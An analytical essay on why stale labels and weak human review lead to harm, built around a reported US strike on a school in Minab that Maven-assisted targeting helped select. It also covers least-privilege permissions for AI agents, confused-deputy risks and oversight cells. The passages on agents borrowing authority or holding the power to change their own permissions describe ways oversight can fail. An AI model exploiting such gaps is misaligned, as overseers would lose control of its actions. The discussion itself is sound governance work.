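In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Torpey attributes the same finding to Bloomberg. Both accounts may rest on a single story, so they don't independently confirm the finding.

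This is a stranded change, although the public accounts report only that the analyst noted changes at the site, not that anyone formally decided to reclassify it as a school. Staff then reviewed the building several times, and each time they could have updated the database but didn't.

A wrong label can survive several reviews. Three independent reviewers who each have a 70% chance of spotting an error will all miss it only 2.7% of the time, but if all three check the label against the same old file, they will all confirm it. A former senior defence official suggested another reason in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but may not look at it again until someone considers a strike.

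Old imagery is an incomplete explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the pictures used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The 2018 image already showed a playground. If the date is right and the pictures were clear enough, they also showed signs of a school, and the reviewers either didn't examine them closely or didn't ask what else the building might be.

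### Warnings and an optional check

Someone may also have been warned that the intelligence was out of date. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts about out-of-date intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

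Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, said that some users expected Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting system, to flag stale records and contradictions, and that it was unclear why. Both accounts can be true if the alerts appeared in one program and the users were relying on another, or if different people saw different screens. Users who dismiss alerts need a rule that makes dismissal harder, but those who take the absence of an alert to mean the records are sound need to know what the software checks.

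American targeting doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting them. That review may have been the human check 24 to 48 hours before a strike that Semafor's sources described in March.

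The commanders had little time for checks on the day itself, when more than 1,000 targets were struck in 24 hours. But a school is a fixed target, and the attackers chose when to begin, so they could have checked it beforehand. If checking one fixed target against recent imagery and public maps took 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, or about two days for 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and some sites would take far longer, but the estimate suggests that a basic check of the opening list depended more on priorities than on speed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes a related legal argument that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

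The central target database, MIDB, made such errors more likely. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. An age warning on such data would appear so often that staff might well learn to ignore it, as the Citigroup trader ignored a window of 711 warnings.

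### An inquiry without a published report

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An officer from outside the command then led an independent investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, which Central Command has held since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. By then, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel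 cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026), senators had added a provision to a defence bill that would restrict the travel expenses of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until his department released certain information. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, and the elections passed without its release.

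A more routine review wasn't completed either. American forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, and staff finished them within a week. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time, but one of the sources disagreed. The sources also said that only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with the people involved, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

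That restriction creates another stranded change. When a cell finds a stale label, it should check other labels of the same age and source, because whatever let the first go out of date has probably affected them too. The people who maintain those labels can't make this check unless they learn the cause.

On 17 September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It judged that the failure to update the database and confirm the building's use was more than negligence, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the building itself and had acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). Recklessness here means attacking despite being aware of a substantial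 risk that the target was civilian, which is different from knowing it was a school. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that nobody had done it on purpose.

### AI's part in the strike

Early reporting pointed to human error as the cause of the strike, though many people were quick to blame AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that people had made the mistake and that the target came from a long-standing military list. Lawfare also blamed the Defense Department's "deeply flawed decision-making process" for choosing targets, whether or not AI was involved.

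By the autumn, officials familiar with the unreleased report were describing a larger role for AI. They told Bloomberg that the report cites flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had taken hours now took minutes. The Decoder adds that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the public reports don't establish what Claude did with the Minab site.

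Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Bloomberg that other people are responsible for the data and for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the data is mainly the government's responsibility. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The new features show that software could do at least part of the check some users had assumed it was doing, though they don't prove that the earlier version was defective.

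The two explanations are closer than the headlines suggest. People entered the label, and it was years out of date before the war's AI tools read it, so AI did not create the error. Without Maven, the site would still have been in the database as a military facility and might still have made the list. The overreliance came afterwards, when people treated a recommended target as a checked one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths had often come from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders cannot say how much the time saved by the software, people's trust in it and the commanders' haste each contributed.

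In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, places responsibility on those who set up the software. It notes that targeting systems can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, including a search for more recent images. It argues that failing to configure these functions correctly would itself break the duty to take feasible precautions. In a company, an investigator's equivalent question would be who decided how old a label could get before the system stopped relying on it.

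### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent's permissions are also a label. Every program the agent contacts applies them, usually without checking whether the agent still needs the access. The same three failures can occur. A manager can grant the wrong permission, an agent can keep its payroll access after its payroll work ends because nobody proposes removing it, or an administrator can remove access in one system while another still accepts an old digital key.

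The standard remedy is least privilege, giving each user or program only the access its task requires. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends this principle to software processes that act on a person's behalf. That wording predates today's AI agents but fits them. Singapore's IMDA also recommends limiting an agent to the tools and data it needs in its 2026 framework for AI agents.

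It is hard to predict which systems an agent will need. A payroll program performs the same steps every month, but an agent investigating why a payment failed may need to open unexpected systems. NIST's cybersecurity centre raised this problem in a February 2026 concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. The paper invited comments and did not set a standard, so organisations still have to decide this themselves.

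One answer is to give an agent little access at first and grant more for a single task. Suppose an agent has to correct the addresses of 300 customers in a database of 40,000. The cell could let it edit every field of every account permanently, or only the address field of those 300 accounts for four hours. The narrow permission gives it 1,200 account-hours of access, compared with about 350 million in the first year under the broad one. Account-hours measure opportunity and not the chance of harm, but restricting access limits how many accounts a misdirected agent can damage.

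Expiry dates create work for reviewers. If 200 agents each hold five permissions that lapse every day, the cell receives 1,000 renewal requests a day, and its reviewers will soon approve them by habit. How long a permission lasts should therefore depend on the damage it could do. Permission to read a product catalogue might last a year, while permission to delete customer records might cover one batch. Unused permissions can lapse without review. A permission can also expire partway through a linked group of changes, so before starting the group, the system should check that the permission will last long enough to finish or undo the changes.

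Many users of coding agents write broad standing rules to stop permission requests. These rules are role changes, although users probably see them as a way to clear an annoying prompt. They usually have no end date, no second signature and no record of what the user meant to allow. An organisation could let its staff skip prompts for one session but require the cell to approve any permanent rule.

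### Who asks and who approves

NIST's catalogue also calls for separation of duties, the rule that kept the warehouse engineer from signing the aisle 14 change. In an accounts office, for example, one clerk adds new suppliers and another pays them, because someone who could do both could invent a supplier and pay it. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so a reviewer needs to see the permissions an agent already has as well as the new one requested.

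AI agents make it easy to satisfy this rule in form only. If one engineer runs both the agent that requests access and the agent that approves it, that engineer controls both steps. Using two copies of the same model doesn't provide much separation either, because a bad justification that gets past one is likely to get past the other. At least one approver of a serious role change should be a person who doesn't depend on the requester's output or budget.

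Agents can also borrow each other's authority. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. For example, a sales agent that isn't allowed to read salaries asks a reporting agent that is, and the reporting agent includes them in a table. Each agent acts within its own permissions, but the sales agent gets data it shouldn't have. To prevent this, the reporting agent has to act with the requester's rights, not its own, and those rights should be narrowed but never expanded as work passes down a chain.

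The cell should keep the permission to change permissions entirely out of agents' reach, because an agent that holds it can undo every other limit. People also make wrong role changes, and an agent can then act on them very quickly. Amazon blamed its December 2025 fault on access controls that a person had set wrongly.

### When the role belongs to a person

Companies also use software to change what people may do. When a delivery platform suspends a courier's account, it changes the courier's role to one with no work. Platforms often do this because a program has detected suspected fraud, low ratings or an expired document. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) sets rules for such decisions, and its rules on automated management cover self-employed people as well as employees.

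The directive requires human involvement at two points, the decision and its review. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, though software can recommend a suspension. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

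The reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. At least every two years, the platform must also work with the workers' representatives to evaluate how its automated decisions affect people. This can reveal patterns that no single file would show, such as a document scanner rejecting one country's licences more often than another's.

These requirements go further than the EU's older data-protection law, which limits decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green's survey found that such wording can easily allow a token human role. Courts sometimes examine whether the human role was real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions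 as automated. The directive leaves less room for this argument because it specifies who must decide, although a platform could still employ people who confirm every recommendation in seconds.

Written reasons for a suspension may help a courier more than a human reviewer's signature. Suppose a courier renews her driving licence, but the platform's file still shows the old expiry date. The software recommends suspension, and a reviewer who opens the same file agrees. Only the courier is certain to know about this stranded change, and she can send the new licence once she learns why she was suspended. It would be better still if the platform asked her before suspending her, since a courier who earns €600 a week could lose €1,200 if she waits two weeks for an answer.

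Member states started from different positions and had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Spain's "rider law" of 2021, for example, already required platforms to inform workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions, but it did not require that a person decide. In a state that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, because a directive binds only states, but the data-protection rules still apply. The deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge from results whether human decisions under the new laws reverse many wrongful suspensions.

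### Keeping labels current

The analyst's note on Minab and the courier's licence both suggest that each class or role label should have one authoritative record, and that every system that acts on the label should read it from there. A correction made anywhere else should reach that record automatically. It can mark the label as disputed and block irreversible actions until someone decides whether to change the label. With this rule, the 2019 note would have blocked irreversible actions against the site even if nobody had found the time to study it.

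A cell can test whether corrections take effect by making a harmless one. The pharmacy could create a dummy product, have the head pharmacist mark it as "behind the counter" in the ordering system, and time how long the tills take to block an ordinary sale. If the sale still goes through the next morning, real corrections are probably getting lost too. A seeded error in the review queue would not test the route a correction takes.

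A single record has a weakness of its own, because an error in it spreads everywhere. Labels therefore need an expiry date, which turns a missing change into a question that someone has to answer. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 labels, 2% of the correct ones become wrong each year, and every check finds and fixes any error:

| Time between checks | Checks per year | Wrong labels at a typical moment |
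|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | About 940 |
| 5 years | 2,000 | About 480 |
| 1 year | 10,000 | About 100 |

The share of wrong labels is roughly the yearly rate of change times the years between checks, divided by two. Halving the errors therefore takes about twice the work, and real checks also miss things. It takes less work to check most labels rarely and recheck a label just before someone uses it for an irreversible decision. If an operation relies on 1,000 of the 10,000 labels, checking those takes a tenth of the work of a full annual review and focuses on the labels where an error would do the most damage.

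An expired label should change to "unconfirmed", because commanders in a hurry can dismiss a warning beside a label that stays in force. A warehouse could then send a robot through an aisle with an unconfirmed class slowly, but not at full speed. The cell has to choose what "unconfirmed" permits for each type of label, since a stricter default would do harm in some places, as when a nurse loses access to patient records during an emergency. If someone needs to act on an unconfirmed label anyway, a second person should agree and record the reason.

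The check has to use information that the proposer did not supply. For a building, this could be a recent image, a public map or a phone call. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. A person has to review mismatches because public maps contain errors, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school to protect it. For the building in Minab, a mismatch would have given someone a reason to look at the playground, though it would not have proved that the building was a school.

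For an agent's permission, the independent source could be the manager whose data the agent wants to change. For a courier's account, it could be the courier. In each case, the reviewer should answer an open question, such as "What is this building used for today?", before seeing the proposed label. Answering it requires looking for evidence, whereas a reviewer asked "Is this still a military site?" may just say yes.

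## Can the cell say no?

A cell that recognises a harmful change also has to be able to stop it. It needs a formal rule that lets it block a change or roll it back, enough staff to reach the change in time, and the skill to judge it. Reviewers also need protection from people who want the work done faster, because someone who expects to lose their job for blocking a change will seldom block one.

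Formal power is the easiest of these to grant and to show an inspector. Suppose every reviewer in the warehouse can freeze a change to an aisle's class, and an inspector confirms that the freeze button works. A reviewer may still lack the time, knowledge or independence to use it well. One night in December, a single reviewer has eight hours to check 320 proposals, or 90 seconds for each. The reviewer started last month and doesn't know that packing staff use aisle 14 to reach the fire exit. The shift manager, whose bonus depends on parcels per hour, decides whose contracts to renew in January.

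Hiring alone wouldn't fix this. Two newcomers would have three minutes per proposal but still wouldn't know about the exit, and a veteran who did know might let the change through to please the manager.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams

In 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, the Pentagon adopted a plan called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. It assigned about 200 people to the work, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Some worked in the regional commands that run operations, and others joined a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and studied past mistakes.

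Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) report in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* that the teams worked with commanders on target planning and checked that targets were military. The teams also helped draw up "no-strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites, warned where civilians were concentrated, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. Some acted as a red team, whose job is to argue against a plan.

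They did this as advisers, and the commanders made the decisions. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, describes the staff at the commands as advising commanders on civilian harm. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, said he thought the effort was meant to inform commanders rather than constrict them.

Advice can be effective when a commander wants it. Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre, told Senate aides that Admiral Frank Bradley strongly supported the three advisers in his Joint Special Operations Command. Bradley ordered reviews of strikes that had killed civilians by mistake and used the findings to require changes. The advisers' influence depended on Bradley's support, and he has since moved to another post.

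Early in 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the military's top commanders about cutting the programme. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the first, and two rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" and said it needed at least nine of its 16 people. The 65% cut, the mildest option, would have left it with five or six if it had fallen evenly.

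The actual cuts went much deeper:

| Team | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 10 in most accounts, 16 in ProPublica's later one | 1 |
| Joint Special Operations Command | 3 | None |

The figures for the centre come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), senators complained that the Pentagon had closed the special operations office and removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. The first row of the table shows a cut of nearly 90%.

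Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads Central Command, confirmed the fall from ten to one at a Senate hearing but added that "dozens, if not hundreds of people" take part in the process, according to the transcript Senator Kelly's office published in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut* reports that he said the nine who left the team still work on reducing civilian casualties. ProPublica also found that the command had refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Working hours therefore probably fell less sharply than the team's headcount.

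Cooper's answer addresses staffing and skill, but not protection for people who object. A planner who has to deliver a target list by Friday has a reason not to raise doubts about it, while an adviser whose only job is to find civilian risks does not. Dividing the adviser's work among planners can preserve all the expertise but leave nobody free to object.

### The case against extra review

Critics argued that American forces already applied the laws of war and their own targeting rules, so another layer of review duplicated existing checks. In February 2025, the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. Others said extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt an operation quickly. The Independent also reports complaints that more steps made forces less effective in battle.

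None of these accounts includes a measurement of delay. The commanders, who would have suffered from any delay, asked to keep the teams, and Central Command credited the teams with making its strikes more accurate. The critics have a better case on efficiency, because the programme was slow to get organised. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the programme's steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began.

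An adviser's work partly duplicates that of lawyers and intelligence staff, who also examine targets. But a lawyer generally has to judge a strike on the facts in the file, so a strike on a school can pass a legal check if the file describes the school as a naval building. An adviser with a current map of schools and clinics might notice the error.

Legal reviewers also need protection. Hegseth dismissed the military's top lawyers a month after he took office. A defence official told CNN that the dismissals were an easy way to put the entire legal corps "on notice". That is one official's reading of his motives, but anyone relying on legal review in place of the advisers has to ask whether lawyers still feel free to object.

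### Did the cuts make later strikes deadlier?

Former staff believe the programme could have made a difference in Iran. Months before a campaign, they would have mapped civilian sites and updated the no-strike list. The school in Minab appeared on public maps, so they could have found it. The number of staff would also have mattered, because a basic check of the first day's targets would have taken an estimated 333 hours, or about four working days for ten people and about 42 for one.

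However, the Minab site was mislabelled before the programme existed and stayed so while the programme was fully staffed. The teams may not have looked at the site until planners considered striking it, and by then most of them had gone. The public record doesn't show whether a full team would have caught the mistake.

The link is harder to establish for Yemen. The American air campaign there in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, by the Pentagon's count, and most of the deaths came from two strikes. In mid-April, Central Command told The Intercept (2025) that its civilian-harm team would continue "for the foreseeable future", so at least part of the team was probably still in place for some of the campaign. Even so, the staff may have had little influence, since a defence official later said that the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the Yemen strikes.

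Other policies changed at the same time. Officials told ProPublica that the administration had lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target. Strikes also increased. In Somalia, monitors counted 21 strikes and 189 deaths in 2024, compared with at least 125 strikes and up to 359 deaths in the first year of President Trump's second term. These totals include fighters, so they don't show how many civilians died. A rise in civilian deaths could come from missing advisers, looser rules or more strikes, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

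The counts also depend partly on people who lost their jobs. With fewer people to assess reports of harm, an official total can fall even if the harm grows. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded reports of at least 224 civilians killed in the Yemen campaign, 71 more than the Pentagon acknowledged. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the official figure for 2025 leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

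In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the programme's effect. These might have provided better evidence, but the Pentagon disagreed with the recommendation. That leaves the commanders' warning, given before the strikes in Iran, that the risk of hitting the wrong targets would rise. They had good reason to know, so their warning is meaningful evidence that the cuts increased the risk, but we can't infer from it how many deaths the teams would have prevented.

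### Oversight that exists on paper

The Center of Excellence survived because Congress had required it by law. *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations*, a Just Security article by a CIVIC employee, reports that Congress provided $11.6 million for civilian-harm work in the 2026 budget. The Pentagon had earlier estimated the plan needed $72.8 million.

The Pentagon and its inspector general disagreed about what the law required. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department complied because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also assigns specific work to the official and the centre. For example, the official has to oversee compliance with the policy, and the centre was supposed to have a database of civilian harm, which the Army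 had stopped funding.

Staff can also lack access to the decisions they are meant to examine. According to The Intercept, the centre's remaining nine people are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. One defence official thought that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. If so, restoring the posts would achieve little unless staff also had the right to examine strikes.

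More capable software doesn't remove this problem. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant developed by the centre cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97%. If that figure holds, one person could produce about 33 times as many assessments. But it measures speed, not accuracy, and faster assessments won't protect civilians if commanders are allowed to strike without reading them.

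The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret a system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene and to override, reverse or disregard those outputs.

Overriding and reversing are formal powers, and an inspector can test whether the controls work. Interpreting outputs and resisting automation bias depend on skill and time. A reviewer who can do both at ten changes an hour might manage neither at a hundred, so to show that its overseers have these abilities, a company has to state the workload at which it tested them. Mitchell and colleagues find that governance frameworks give little attention to whether people can realistically meet such requirements at each decision. A company could check by planting known errors among the changes its overseers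 review at normal volume. None of the listed abilities protects an overseer from a manager who resents every refusal.

### Losing the skill to judge

The civilian-harm programme was short of skilled people even before the cuts. Officials from 14 parts of the Pentagon told the Inspector General that they had trouble hiring and training qualified staff. The armed forces had no standard way to identify people who could analyse a civilian environment or act as a red team. Most commands had set up a cell to assess reports of civilian harm, but only a few had practised using it, and the Joint Staff had not given these cells a standard list of questions to answer.

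Such a team takes months to rebuild after the order is given. In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time posts, and by August it seemed likely to return in part. CIVIC found that the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people by the end of 2024, about 28 months after the plan began, or roughly six a month. At that pace, going from two dozen people to 70 would take about eight months, not counting training, so a commander who needed the team for a war next month would not have it in time.

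A cell that supervises AI can lose skill even if its staff stay the same. In their review, Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who become "cognitively distant" from code that an agent wrote and then struggle to find and fix even simple faults in it. Experts also rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. Cells are particularly at risk because a reviewer who handles changes from six departments will be an expert in one or two of them at most.

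Newcomers who use AI while they learn a task may never develop the judgement that a veteran risks losing. Refresher sessions can help a veteran but not someone who has never done the work. A cell should therefore recruit people who have done the job, or make new reviewers do it for some months before they approve anything. Much of this evidence comes from people who use AI for their own coding or writing, so it doesn't establish how quickly a reviewer's skills would fade.

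Reserving some decisions for people, as Reid and colleagues suggest, gives reviewers regular practice. Which decisions are reserved matters as much as how many. Suppose each reviewer decides four randomly chosen changes a day without help from the software, or about 80 a month. Each reviewer would then see a type that makes up 1% of changes less than once a month on average. The cell should therefore reserve a larger share of rare and serious changes, such as deletions and new permissions, than of price changes.

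Practising manual control also makes it easier for the cell to refuse. Warehouse staff who can still direct the robots by hand can keep some parcels moving while the software is stopped for an hour. If nobody remembers how, the stoppage closes the warehouse, and managers will press the cell to switch the software back on. An organisation that lets its manual skills lapse therefore makes every later refusal harder, even if the cell keeps all its formal powers.

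### What an outsider can check

An auditor, a regulator or a workers' representative can test a cell's authority without watching its reviewers work. They can start with the refusal rate, which should count only the refusals that stood. If a cell refuses 50 of 1,000 changes and a manager reverses 45 of those refusals, only five changes stay blocked. The auditor should also count changes that their owners withdrew or edited after an objection, since a good cell may settle many disputes before it formally refuses anything.

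Comparing refusal rates in busy and quiet weeks is more informative than a single overall rate. If the rate falls from 5% to 2% whenever the workload doubles, while the mix of changes stays the same, reviewers are probably letting through some changes that they would have stopped with more time.

An unannounced drill can measure how long it takes to stop the system. The measurement should run from the reviewer's decision to the system's last action, including any wait for a manager's permission. If a system makes 600 changes an hour and takes 12 minutes to stop, it makes another 120 changes after the reviewer has decided it is unsafe. A drill at three in the morning will also show whether anyone who can give permission is reachable at night.

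Staffing figures mean little unless the auditor compares them with the workload. A simple test is whether the cell has the minimum number of people it said it needed. Central Command had said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the Iran war began. In May 2026 Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, after a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions. Most munitions don't produce a credible report of civilian harm, so these two numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of neglect. But he also said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, which is a clearer sign that there was more work than the staff could handle.

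Outsiders can also test the cell by sending it a case. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to give US Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon eventually directed Airwars to the Center of Excellence, which by then had nine people.

Someone will always be able to overrule a cell, and sometimes should, because reviewers also make mistakes. An auditor should ask whether that person benefits from faster decisions, and whether they must give a written reason and report the decision to someone else. The same questions apply to whoever controls the reviewers' budget, promotions and contracts. Hegseth could remove his civilian-harm advisers' posts, so he didn't need to overrule them strike by strike.

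The treatment of people who objected is also useful evidence. Bryant criticised the cuts in two newspapers, and the Pentagon put him on leave in March 2025, with his security clearance at risk. He resigned that September. His case is imperfect evidence because he spoke to the press rather than refusing a strike, and he is now a prominent critic of the department. But colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern would have known about it.

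Written orders may not reveal any of this. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the proposals to shrink or close the programme, although the money and most of the staff had already gone. Officials refused to let the inspector general's evaluators watch a steering committee meeting or see the tool that tracked the plan's progress. An auditor who meets the same refusal should rely on payroll records, budgets and staff departure dates, which are harder to withhold and don't depend on the cell's own account of its authority.
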